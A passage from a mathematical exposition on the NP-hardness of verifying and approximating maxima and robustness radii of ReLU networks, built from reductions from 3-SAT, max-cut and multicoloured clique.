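The best assignment attains this value, so we still need to show that no fractional input exceeds it. This step matters because the warm-up network for set cover failed on fractional inputs. Given any input in the box, we round each coordinate to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise, then compare each clause's contribution before and after rounding.

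If the rounded assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, all three of its literals are false, so their values before rounding were at most 1/2. The literal units therefore output 0 before rounding, and the overflow unit can only subtract, so the clause contributed at most 0. After rounding, it contributes exactly 0.

If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, it contributes 1/3 after rounding, so we need to show that it contributed at most 1/3 before. For any ℓ between 0 and 1,

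(2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) ≤ ℓ/3,

because the left side is 0 up to ℓ = 1/2 and equals 2ℓ/3 − 1/3 from there on, which exceeds ℓ/3 only when ℓ > 1. The three literal units together therefore contribute at most L. Subtracting ReLU(L − 1/3) leaves at most the smaller of L and 1/3.

Rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause, so some input whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 attains the maximum, and the identity follows. Soltanalian proves the same inequality by adding up all the clauses and then bounding the total.

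For example, the formula (X or Y or Z) and (not X or not Y or Z) gives a network with three inputs and eight hidden units. At the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), the first clause's literals are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The only active literal unit contributes (2/3)·0.4 ≈ 0.267. The average is 0.4, so the overflow unit subtracts about 0.067, which leaves 0.2. The second clause's literals are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The active literal unit contributes 0.2, and the overflow unit is inactive because the average is exactly 1/3. The network's output is therefore 0.4. Rounding the input gives (1, 0, 0), which satisfies both clauses and raises the output to 2/3, the maximum for m = 2 and u* = 0.

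The identity comes from a technical report by Soltanalian, who acknowledges substantial use of language-model tools to explore proofs and draft the text. This is less of a concern here because the proof above is short, complete and uses only school algebra. Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. The maxima found by an exact optimiser matched those given by the identity, up to rounding errors of less than 10⁻¹⁴.

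### The 8/7 barrier

With three variables there are eight clauses that use each variable once, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so u* = 1 and the network's largest output is 7/3. If we replace the clause (X or Y or Z) with a second copy of another clause, setting all three variables to false satisfies all eight clauses, and the largest output is 8/3. Both networks have 32 hidden units, and their maxima differ by a factor of 8/7.

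We can solve a formula with three variables by trying every assignment, but a gap of almost this size is hard to detect in long formulas. Johan Håstad showed in a 2001 paper that, for every ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a 7/8 + ε fraction of the clauses.

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm returned, for every network whose output maximum M is positive, an upper bound U with M ≤ U ≤ a·M for some constant a below 8/7. Since a < 8/7, we can choose ε > 0 small enough that a·(7/8 + ε) < 1. For a satisfiable formula, M is at least m/3, so U is too. For a formula of the other kind, M is at most (7/8 + ε)·m/3, so U is below m/3. Comparing U with m/3 would therefore separate the two kinds of formula, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

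For a = 1.1, ε = 1/40 is small enough, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is less than 1. Soltanalian also uses ε = 1/40, which gives the gap between m/3 and 3m/10 and rules out approximation factors below 10/9. He wants to show that the problem stays hard when the weights contain random noise, and any fixed gap is enough for that.

A reduction to the clause network cannot prove hardness of approximation for factors larger than 8/7. A random assignment makes a clause on three different variables true with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, and some assignment does at least as well. The maximum output is therefore between 7m/24 and m/3. An algorithm that counts the clauses and returns m/3 guarantees a factor of 8/7, and Håstad's theorem implies that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a smaller constant on these networks.

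### The cut network

The clause network needs negative output weights, but hardness does not depend on them. In the cut network, every output weight is 1. It has one input per node of a graph and two hidden units per edge, and it computes

g(x) = the sum over the edges {i, j} of ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i) = the sum over the edges of |x_i − x_j|.

If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs split the nodes into two groups. Each edge adds 1 to the output if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise, so the output is the number of edges that the split cuts.

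Fractional inputs cannot give a larger output than inputs of 0 and 1. When all inputs but one are fixed, each term |x_i − x_j| is convex in the remaining input, and so is their sum. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so moving this input to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger output never lowers the output. Doing this for each input in turn produces a split whose cut is at least as large as the original output. The maximum output over the unit box is therefore the maximum cut.

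A triangle has a maximum cut of 2. At the starting point (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), the output is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.0. Moving the first input to 1 raises the output to 1.4, while moving it to 0 would lower it to 0.8. Moving the second input to 0 then raises the output to 2.0. The third input can move to 0 or 1 without changing the output.

Rounding every input to the nearer end of its range at once can lower the output, unlike in the clause network. With a single edge, the input (1, 0.6) gives an output of 0.4, but rounding it to (1, 1) gives 0.

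Håstad's 2001 paper also shows that approximating the maximum cut within any factor below 17/16 is NP-hard. An upper bound on the cut network's maximum output is also an upper bound on the maximum cut, with the same approximation factor, so no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a factor below 17/16 on cut networks unless P = NP. This lower bound on the approximation factor, 1.0625, is weaker than the 8/7 ≈ 1.143 from the clause network, but it applies to a simpler class of networks. The cut network is a convex function of its input, and its minimum is 0, which it reaches when all the inputs are equal, so only its maximum is hard to compute.

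The cut network's output is at most the number of edges, because no edge contributes more than 1. A random split cuts half the edges on average, so this upper bound is within a factor of 2 of the maximum. Semidefinite relaxations, a kind of convex optimisation, reduce the guaranteed factor to about 1.14.

### How a constant removes every factor

The barriers of 8/7 and 17/16 leave room for a verifier that is always within, say, a factor of 2. Subtracting a constant from the output closes this gap. Let g be the clause network of a formula with m clauses, and define

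G(x) = ReLU(g(x) − (m/3 − 1/6)).

If some assignment satisfies the formula, g reaches m/3 and the maximum of G is 1/6. If every assignment leaves at least one clause unsatisfied, the identity gives g ≤ m/3 − 1/3 everywhere in the box. The input to the final ReLU is then at most −1/6, so G is 0 everywhere.

For the satisfiable formula with eight clauses, the constant is 5/2 and the maximum of G is 8/3 − 5/2 = 1/6. For the unsatisfiable formula, g is at most 7/3, which is below 5/2, so G is always 0.

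Any algorithm that returns U with M ≤ U ≤ a·M must return 0 when the maximum is 0 and at least 1/6 when the maximum is 1/6, so it would decide whether the formula is satisfiable. This holds for any factor a, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the network, because a·0 = 0. The argument needs only the NP-hardness of 3-SAT, not Håstad's theorem. The minimum of the narrow networks in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* is hard to approximate for the same reason.

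The final ReLU adds a second hidden layer with a single unit. Without it, the network has one hidden layer and its maximum is 1/6 − u*/3, which is 1/6 for a satisfiable formula and at most −1/6 otherwise. Deciding whether the maximum is positive is therefore NP-hard even with one hidden layer. This doesn't show that approximating the maximum is hard, because the maximum can be negative and an approximation factor makes no sense for negative numbers. A proof that approximation is hard for one hidden layer needs networks whose maximum is never negative.

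### One hidden layer is enough

Such a proof had already appeared before Soltanalian's report. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, study the positivity problem, which asks whether a network with one hidden layer and no biases has a positive output at any input. They prove that it is NP-complete, using a cut network in which every edge has a whole-number weight w_ij that may be negative:

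f(x) = the sum over the edges {i, j} of w_ij·|x_i − x_j|.

With negative weights, f need not be convex in each input, so the rounding argument for the ordinary cut network fails. Froese and colleagues instead sort the inputs by size. Each |x_i − x_j| is the sum of the gaps between consecutive sorted values from the smaller of the two to the larger, so f(x) is the sum, over all gaps, of the gap's length times the total weight of the edges that cross it. The edges that cross a gap are all the edges between nodes above it and nodes below it, so they form a cut. If f(x) is positive, at least one of these cuts has positive weight. Conversely, if a cut has positive weight, setting the inputs to 1 on one side and 0 on the other gives that weight as the output.

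For example, take three nodes with w₁₂ = 1, w₂₃ = 1 and w₁₃ = −3, and the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5). The output is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.2. The sorted values are 0.2 (node 1), 0.5 (node 3) and 0.9 (node 2). The gap of 0.3 separates node 1 from the others, a cut of weight −2. The gap of 0.4 separates node 2 from the others, a cut of weight 2. Multiplying each gap by the weight of its cut and adding the results gives −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, the same output, and the cut around node 2 is the positive one.

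Deciding whether a weighted graph has a cut of positive weight is also NP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella show this by a reduction from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a cut with density above a given fraction a/b. The density of a cut is the number of edges it cuts divided by the number of pairs of nodes it separates. The reduction connects every pair of nodes and, up to a common factor, gives a pair weight b − a if the original graph has an edge there and −a if it does not. A cut with e edges that separates p pairs then has weight b·e − a·p, which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b. The three-node example comes from the path 1–2–3 and the fraction 3/4. Only the cut that separates node 2 from the other two nodes has density above 3/4, since it cuts both edges and has density 1.

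These networks have no biases, so scaling an input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. The hardness therefore carries over to every input set that contains a small ball around the origin and, after moving the centre, to almost any set that a verifier might reasonably use. Earlier proofs relied on the unit box, so verification could still have been easy on other sets, such as an ℓ₂ ball. Froese and colleagues show that it is hard there too, even when the input set and the output threshold are fixed in advance.

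The same theorem limits approximation. An algorithm that approximates the maximum within a constant factor C is defined as one that returns a number A with

A ≤ M ≤ C·A.

A must be positive if M is positive and 0 if M is 0. Checking whether A is positive therefore solves the positivity problem, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP. According to the paper, earlier proofs that approximation is hard needed networks with either an unlimited number of layers or three hidden layers.

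No A satisfies the definition if M is negative and C is greater than 1. For M = −1 and C = 2, A would have to be both at most −1 and at least −1/2. Read literally, the statement about all networks with one hidden layer would then be trivially true, without assuming that P and NP differ. The proof avoids this problem because its networks output 0 at the centre of the ball, so their maximum is never negative. The hard part is deciding whether the maximum is 0 or positive. The proof also works for factors that grow with the size of the network, not just for constants.

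In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, a later paper, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) obtain the same contrast by choosing the output bias. They start from a graph whose nodes have k colours and ask whether it contains a clique, a set of nodes that are all connected to each other, with one node of each colour. They build a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, since they mainly study hardness for networks with few inputs. Its maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it does not. For k = 10, the two values are 55 and at most 54, which rules out only approximation factors below 55/54, or about 1.02. Setting the output bias to 1 − k − k(k − 1)/2 makes the maximum 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 otherwise. The abstract of the September 2026 version states that approximating the maximum within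 any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

### When a ratio of outputs means anything

Changing the bias shifts the network's maximum by a constant, but the weights, the best inputs and the difficulty of the clique problem stay the same. The two eight-clause networks show how much the ratio of the maxima depends on the bias.

| Constant added to the output | Maximum, satisfiable formula | Maximum, unsatisfiable formula | Ratio |
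|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38/3 | 37/3 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 8/3 | 7/3 | 1.14 |
| −2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| −7/3 | 1/3 | 0 | infinite |
| −5/2 | 1/6 | −1/6 | undefined |

The difference between the two maxima is 1/3 in every row. Similarly, if a verifier's upper bound is loose by a fixed amount, adding a large constant to the network's output brings the ratio of the bound to the true maximum close to 1, and adding a suitable negative constant makes the ratio as large as desired. A reported ratio is therefore informative only if an output of zero has a meaning independent of the verifier.

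Measuring the maximum output from 0 makes sense for the cut network, because its output counts edges and its smallest value is 0. For other networks, one can instead measure the maximum from the smallest output over the same box. Ratios between such differences stay the same when a constant is added to the output or the output is multiplied by a positive number.

The smallest output of the clause network is always −m/6. The three literal units of a clause contribute at least max(0, 2L − 1), and the overflow unit subtracts ReLU(L − 1/3), so each clause contributes at least −1/6. Every clause reaches this minimum when all the inputs are 1/2. The spread, which is the largest output minus the smallest, is therefore m/3 + m/6 = m/2 for satisfiable formulas and at most about 7m/24 + m/6 = 11m/24 for the hard unsatisfiable ones. Approximating the spread within any factor below 12/11 is thus NP-hard,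 even though adding a constant to the output doesn't change the spread.

This protection fails for networks with two hidden layers. The final ReLU in G replaces negative values with 0. Since g is negative when all the inputs are 1/2, the smallest output of G is 0 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The spread of G is 1/6 for satisfiable formulas and 0 for the others, so no finite approximation factor is achievable.

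In a classifier, the sign of the output matters because zero is the decision boundary. Guaranteeing any approximation factor for the margin is then too much to expect, because it would settle every case exactly. Suppose a verifier always certified a margin of at least μ/a when a network's output never exceeded −μ, for any μ > 0. It would prove every such network safe, however large a was. The network g(x) − (m/3 − 1/6) has a margin of at least 1/6 when the formula is unsatisfiable and a positive maximum when it is satisfiable, so the verifier would decide 3-SAT.

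## Why no approximation factor can be guaranteed for the robustness radius

A small extension of the clause network rules out every approximation factor for the robustness radius in every ℓ_p norm, including ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞. The argument against approximating the margin does not carry over to the radius, because the radius is a distance and cannot change sign. The set-cover proof rules out only factors up to about ln N for a network with N hidden units.

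### A radius that is either below 1/2 or infinite

The clause network's output maximum, (m − u*)/3, is its maximum over the unit box, whereas an attacker who is limited only by distance can leave the box. Take the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses on three variables. Inside the box the network never exceeds 7/3, but at the input (2, 0, 0) its output is 4. Clipping each input before it reaches the clause network closes this loophole:

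clip(x_i) = ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(x_i − 1).

This equals x_i between 0 and 1, stays at 0 below that range and stays at 1 above it. Let g be the clause network of a formula with n variables and m clauses, and define

F(x) = g(clip(x₁), …, clip(x_n)) − (m/3 − 1/6).

The starting point x₀ has every input at 1/2. There g is −m/6, so F is −m/2 + 1/6, which is negative.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is at most m/3 − 1/3 and F is at most −1/6 at every input, however far from x₀, so no change to the input alters the answer and the radius is infinite. If some assignment satisfies the formula, F is 1/6 at that assignment, which differs from x₀ by exactly 1/2 in each coordinate, so the ℓ∞ radius is below 1/2.

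Its exact value follows from an identity in Soltanalian's proof. For a literal with value ℓ,

(2/3)·ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) = |ℓ − 1/2|/3 + ℓ/3 − 1/6.

If every input is within t of 1/2, the three literal units of a clause contribute at most t + L − 1/2, where L is the average of the literal values. The overflow unit subtracts whatever part of L exceeds 1/3, so the clause contributes at most t − 1/6. Summing over the clauses shows that F is at most mt − m/2 + 1/6, which is positive only if t exceeds 1/2 − 1/(6m). Moving in a straight line from x₀ towards a satisfying assignment attains this bound, so the ℓ∞ radius is exactly 1/2 − 1/(6m) for every satisfiable formula. For the satisfiable formula with eight clauses, the radius is 23/48 (about 0.479).

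When the formula is unsatisfiable, R is infinite, so an algorithm with a finite approximation factor must return infinity. When the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm must return less than 1/2 to be sound. A polynomial-time algorithm with any finite factor would therefore decide 3-SAT.

### Giving every network a finite radius

One might reply that the guarantee should apply only to networks whose answer can change somewhere. An extra input z, which starts at 0, meets this condition. Choose a large distance D and let

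F_D(x, z) = F(x) + (m + 1)·ReLU(z − D).

An adversarial example now always exists, because raising z far enough makes the output positive. For example, the rest of the network gives −m/2 + 1/6 at x₀, and setting z = D + 1/2 adds (m + 1)/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, F is negative everywhere, so z has to exceed D in any adversarial example. In any ℓ_p norm, a change is at least as large as its largest coordinate, so the radius in this case is between D and D + 1/2.

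| Norm | Radius, satisfiable formula | Radius, unsatisfiable formula | Factor ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | less than 1/2 | at least D | 2D |
| ℓ₂ | less than √n/2 | at least D | 2D/√n |
| ℓ₁ | less than n/2 | at least D | 2D/n |

The values in the satisfiable column come from leaving z unchanged and moving each of the n other inputs by 1/2. In ℓ∞, comparing the certified radius r with 1/2 shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, r < 1/2, and if it isn't, an approximation factor of at most 2D guarantees r ≥ D/(2D) = 1/2. The same argument works for ℓ2 and ℓ1, with thresholds √n/2 and n/2.

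The number D appears in the network only as a bias and takes about log₂ D binary digits to write down, so the reduction still runs in polynomial time when D = 2ⁿ. For a formula with 100 variables, the ℓ₁ radius is then either below 50 or above 10³⁰. More generally, for any polynomial p, setting D = 2^(p(n)) rules out polynomial-time approximation within a factor of that order, unless P = NP.

Anyone can find the guaranteed adversarial example, which uses z, by reading the weights, so it gives an attacker no advantage. The hard part is deciding whether a far closer one exists.

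### Why the set-cover networks give only a logarithm

The logarithmic inapproximability theorem of Weng and colleagues is weaker than this result in every norm, including the ℓ₁ norm for which they state it. It also relies on the hardness of approximating set cover, which is harder to prove than the NP-hardness of 3-SAT used above. The shape of the set-cover networks prevents them from giving a stronger result.

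In a set-cover network, raising an input never lowers the output, because selecting more sets never uncovers an element. For any network with this property, the ℓ∞ radius is easy to compute by bisection, because if some change of ℓ∞ size t succeeds, raising every input by t succeeds too. If this radius is t* and the network has d inputs, the ℓ₁ radius lies between t* and d·t*, so t* approximates it within a factor of d. For set-cover networks, the greedy certificate improves this factor to about ln n for n elements, which is nearly the best possible.

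In the clause network, no single change is safe to try first, because raising an input makes some literals truer and others falser. Finding any successful x means solving the formula. So the logarithmic factor is right for set-cover networks, but we can infer little from it about ReLU networks in general.

Set cover also gives a logarithmic bound for a related problem. A global contrastive reason is roughly a set of input features such that altering them changes a network's answers across a data set D. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest such set within a factor of about ln |D|, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The proof encodes a version of set cover in which the selected sets need only cover a given number of elements.

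### Hardness results for counterfactual explanations

The closest published theorem to the any-factor result comes from research on explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have produced a different decision, such as the income at which a bank would have granted a refused loan. The smallest such change is also the smallest adversarial perturbation. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, cite the logarithmic bound as the one earlier result on approximation and prove a much larger one. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the counterfactual problem within a factor of 2^(p(n)), where n is the number of nodes in the network and p is any polynomial, even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

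Unlike the robustness radius problem, their problem minimises the squared difference between the network's output and a requested output, plus a weight λ times the cost of changing the input. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per literal and requests the output 0. The network outputs 0 if the input encodes a satisfying assignment and at least an exponentially large number M otherwise. For a satisfying assignment, the objective is at most λ times the largest possible cost of a change. For any other input, it is at least M², and M is large enough that the ratio of the second bound to the first exceeds 2^(p(n)).

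The exponential factor thus comes entirely from the penalty for a wrong output. The inputs in the theorem are 0 or 1, so if distance is the number of flipped inputs, every successful change has a distance between 1 and the number of inputs, and the distances of two successful changes cannot differ by an exponential factor. For distance, the proof shows only that a polynomial-time algorithm may fail to find any successful change when one exists. Artelt and colleagues note that a small λ recovers the problem of finding the smallest successful change, but an approximation guarantee for the combined objective does not give one for the distance.

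They also state that their findings do not cover continuous features. Their network fails with such features because setting every input to 1/2 yields the requested output 0 for every formula, satisfiable or not. A clause's hidden unit receives a weighted sum that is at least M when its three literal inputs are 0 and at most 0 when any one of them is 1. Changing one literal from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the sum by at least its full starting value, so when all three are 1/2 the sum is negative and the unit is inactive. Another hidden unit per variable prevents a literal and its negation from both being 1, and it is also inactive when both are 1/2. The clause network avoids this failure because its literal units output 0 at 1/2, which is why the construction with z and D works for real-valued inputs and a plain distance.

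### Whether the weights have to be large

Nobody would train F_D, which contains a bias of 2ⁿ and an input whose only purpose is to provide a distant adversarial example. The bias can at least be represented, since an ordinary 32-bit floating-point number can hold 2¹⁰⁰ exactly. In Soltanalian's version of the clause part, every hidden unit has at most three inputs, and its weights and bias lie between −1 and 1. Still, it would be reassuring for verification if removing the large numbers also removed the large factors.

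They shrink in shallow networks but don't disappear. One example is the weighted cut network from the proof that the positivity problem is NP-complete, which has one hidden layer, no biases and weights of −1, 0 and 1. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) also connects this problem to surjectivity, because a network with one hidden layer and no biases takes every real value exactly when its output is positive somewhere and negative somewhere.

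Let f(x) be the sum of w_ij·|x_i − x_j| over the edges of a graph with n nodes and whole-number weights, and let W be the weight of its heaviest cut. Add one input c and choose a whole number K:

F(x, c) = K·f(x) − c, starting from x = 0 and c = 1.

The output at the start is −1. Two cases follow.

- If no cut has positive weight, f is never positive, so the answer changes only when c falls below 0. The radius is exactly 1 in every ℓ_p norm.
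- If W is at least 1, move the nodes on one side of the heaviest cut up by t, those on the other side down by t, and c down by t. The output is 2tKW − (1 − t), which is positive once t exceeds 1/(2KW + 1). No change of ℓ∞ size t makes f larger than 2tW, so this is the exact ℓ∞ radius.

The ratio between the two cases is at least 2K + 1 in ℓ∞, 2K/√n in ℓ₂, and 2K/n in ℓ₁.

The network can use K copies of each hidden unit instead of a large weight K, and |w_ij| copies with output weight 1 or −1 instead of a weight w_ij. For the three-node graph with weights 1, 1 and −3, the heaviest cut has weight 2. With K = 10, the network has 102 hidden units, including two that pass on c, and its ℓ∞ radius is 1/41. Changing the weights to 1, −3 and −3 leaves no cut with positive weight, and the radius rises to 1. The input c now serves as both the threshold and the escape route, and every attack described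 here keeps all inputs between −1 and 1. Limiting inputs to a fixed range, as with image pixels, therefore does not remove the gap.

Let A be the sum of all |w_ij|. The network has N = 2KA + 2 hidden units. The weights in the NP-hard cut problem grow only polynomially with the graph, so K can be any fixed power of A. For every ε > 0, a large enough power makes K greater than N^(1−ε) when A is large. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ∞ radius of such networks within N^(1−ε) unless P = NP.

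For this family, an ℓ∞ change of size t makes K·f at most 2KAt and lowers c by at most t, so no change of size 1/N succeeds. The true radius is never above 1, so always reporting 1/N guarantees a factor of N. This is a poor guarantee, but no fast algorithm can improve it by more than an arbitrarily small power of N.

A deeper network can recover the exponential factor without larger weights. The value f(x) feeds into two identical ReLU units, and each unit in the next layer adds the outputs of both. Each such layer doubles the signal, so k layers multiply it by K = 2^k, or 1,024 for ten layers, while all the weights remain −1, 0 or 1. A few more units per layer carry c to the output. Weight size therefore matters only in combination with depth, since the two together determine how steeply the output can rise.

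The shallow version also limits a conditional result about algorithms. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer and changes measured in ℓ∞, solving a certain auxiliary optimisation problem within a factor γ is enough to either find an adversarial example within γδ of the input or certify that none exists within δ. For the cut networks with K copies and δ = 1/(2K), a method that did this with any γ up to 2K would determine whether the graph has a positive cut. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can solve the auxiliary problem within a factor γ for all networks, even with γ as large as N^(1−ε), though one may do so for particular networks.

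These factors describe growing families of networks, and the conclusion is much weaker at a fixed size. A network with about 10,000 hidden units can have K = 50 and A = 100, which gives a ratio of at least 101 between the two cases. But the hard cut problem puts a nonzero weight on every pair of nodes, so a total weight of 100 allows at most 14 nodes, and a program can try all 8,191 cuts almost instantly. Whether trained networks come near these worst cases is an empirical question.

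## Whether the problem gets easier with additive error, few inputs or noisy weights

No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a useful ratio between the true radius and the certified one, but this is a demanding requirement. A user might accept a bound that is off by a fixed amount, or might care only about networks with few inputs. The hard networks might also depend on exact weights, in which case a little noise would make them easy. Each of these changes removes some of the difficulty, and recent theorems show how much remains.

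### Additive error on a fixed scale

Rescaling a network's last layer rescales every additive error by the same factor, so a bound on that error is meaningful only if the output's scale is fixed. One way to fix the scale is to require the output to stay between 0 and 1 on the whole input box.

This convention does not help. The network G from the earlier argument about factors, a clause network with a constant subtracted and a final ReLU, has a maximum of 1/6 if its formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Multiplying its output by 6 gives a network with outputs between 0 and 1 whose maximum is exactly 1 or exactly 0. A polynomial-time algorithm that returned upper bounds with an additive error below 1 would return less than 1 for every unsatisfiable formula and at least 1 for every satisfiable one, so it would decide 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, then, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better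 worst-case guarantee than a program that always returns 1, whose error is at most 1. If the estimate may be too high or too low, the limit is 1/2, which a program that always returns 1/2 achieves.

The task is not much harder than exact verification either. A complete verifier can estimate the maximum by checking whether any input gives an output above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Seven such checks locate the maximum to within 0.01, and each is a problem in NP.

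The other way to fix the scale is to limit the weights. The clause network has one hidden layer, and all its weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. Håstad's gap problem, which is NP-hard, is to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 9/10 of the clauses can be true together. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. These differ by at least m/30, so comparing an estimate with the midpoint, 19m/60, distinguishes the two cases if the estimate's error is below m/60. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below m/60 unless P = NP. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the network has 4,000 hidden units, its maximum is at most about 333, and m/60 is about 16.7.

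For upper bounds we can find the exact limit. Håstad's theorem also holds with any fraction above 7/8 in place of 9/10, so we can make the difference between the two maxima as close to m/24 as we like. Therefore, no polynomial-time upper bound can guarantee an error of at most cm for any constant c < 1/24. Always answering m/3 guarantees an error of at most m/24 if every clause uses three different variables, because some assignment then satisfies at least 7/8 of the clauses.

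The hardness result for networks six units wide in *Iterated Narrow Networks* covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid as well as ReLU. The task is to distinguish networks with outputs between 0 and 1 that can produce an output within a tolerance δ of a bad region from those whose outputs all stay more than 2δ away from it.

Allowing additive error helps when the network has few inputs and its output cannot change quickly. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any input. We can divide the unit box into small cubes with sides of 2η/L and evaluate the network at the centre of each. Every input is within η/L of a centre in ℓ∞, so the largest value found is within η of the maximum. With L = 10 and η = 0.1, there are 50 cubes along each dimension, so this takes 2,500 evaluations for two inputs but about 10³⁴ for 20.

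### Few inputs and one hidden layer

Exact verification is also feasible when there are few inputs. Each hidden unit in the first layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. These boundaries divide the input space into cells, and a network with one hidden layer is linear within each cell. Linear programming finds the maximum in each cell, and the largest of these is the network's maximum.

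The number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. For one hidden layer of 50 units it is at most:

| Inputs | Cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | about 2.4 million |
| 10 | about 13 billion |
| 50 or more | about 10¹⁵ |

Soltanalian used a version of this method to check his constructions on networks with three inputs and 32 hidden units. The maximum always occurs where three planes meet. There are 38 planes, one for each hidden unit and six for the faces of the box, so he had to check 8,436 triples of planes for each network.

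With more hidden layers, the boundaries of each layer subdivide the cells of the previous one. Froese and colleagues show in their paper on zonotope containment that the whole procedure takes time n^(hd)·poly(N) for h hidden layers of at most n units, d inputs and an encoding of N bits. This is polynomial for fixed d and h, but the exponent grows with d. An algorithm with a running time such as 2^d·N² would be far more useful, because the number of inputs would affect only the constant in front. Algorithms of this kind exist for some questions about networks. For example, an algorithm can decide in time (d + 1)^d·poly(N) whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output.

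Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm approximates the maximum of a ReLU network over a region given by linear constraints, within any factor, in time ρ(d)·N^(o(d)) for any function ρ. This holds for every fixed number of hidden layers, including one. The exponent must therefore grow in proportion to d, as it does in the enumeration. The theorem does not rule out an exponent such as d/10 instead of d, which would be much faster in practice.

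The proof uses the clique network described earlier, whose maximum shows whether a graph has a clique with one node of each of k colours. It has one input per colour, and each node gets a whole-number label. To select a node, an attacker sets the input for its colour to the node's label. The output is a sum of narrow spikes of height 1, each made of three hidden units:

- for each node, a spike where the input for its colour equals its label;
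- for each edge, a spike where the two inputs for its colours add up to the sum of the two labels.

No two pairs of labels may have the same sum. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the network could not distinguish the pair 1, 4 from the pair 2, 3, since both add up to 5. The labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 avoid such collisions, and the labels in this sequence grow no faster than the cube of the number of nodes.

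Suppose three nodes of different colours have the labels 1, 2 and 4. If all three edges are present, the input (1, 2, 4) reaches three node spikes and three edge spikes, so the output is 6. Without the edge between the nodes labelled 1 and 4, the output at that input is 5, and no other input gives a higher output. An output bias of −5 turns these maxima into 1 and 0, so an approximation within any factor is enough to distinguish the two cases.

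Checking every choice of one node per colour takes about V^k steps for a graph with V nodes and k colours, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm reduces the exponent to o(k). The network's size N is polynomial in V and its number of inputs d is about k, so an algorithm with running time N^(o(d)) would find cliques faster than the hypothesis allows.

The robustness radius inherits this hardness. Froese and colleagues also build a version h of the network without biases, in which an extra input y takes the place of the constant 1. Its output is positive somewhere exactly when the graph has the clique. As with the weighted cut network, add one more input c, choose a large whole number K, and consider

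F(x, y, c) = K·h(x, y) − c, starting from x = 0, y = 0 and c = 1.

Without a clique, h is never positive and the ℓ∞ radius is again 1. With a clique, let B be the largest label. Then h outputs 1 at the clique's labels with y = 1, and scaling that input down scales the output in proportion. Changing each input by at most t therefore allows h to reach t/B while c drops to 1 − t. The network's output is then Kt/B − 1 + t, which is positive once t exceeds B/(B + K). The radii in the two cases differ by a factor of at least 1 + K/B, and K can be exponentially large because the network stores it as a single weight. So even for networks with few inputs, approximating the radius takes time with an exponent proportional to d, unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails.

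### One input and a narrow, deep network

A network with a single input and one hidden layer of n units has at most n + 1 intervals to check. Deeper networks lose this advantage, since each further layer can multiply the number of intervals. Froese and colleagues show that verifying networks with one input is NP-hard when the number of layers is unlimited, and *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* shows that this holds even with four units per layer.

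A single real number can encode any number of true-or-false values in its digits. The construction uses base 4 with only the digits 1 (true) and 3 (false). Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network can therefore read the first digit with a continuous function that equals 1 up to 1/2, rises linearly to 3 at 3/4 and stays there. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2 and a ReLU network computes a continuous function.

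For example, the assignment true, false, true has the digits 1, 3, 1 and the code

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

The code 29/64 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, so its first digit is 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit gives 13/16, which is above 3/4, so the next digit is 3. Repeating the step gives 1/4, whose digit is 1. The network performs one such step for each variable. After reading each digit, it puts the digit back at the end of the number, so it recovers the original code once it has read them all and can scan the code again for the next clause. A second number records which clauses the assignment has failed to satisfy.

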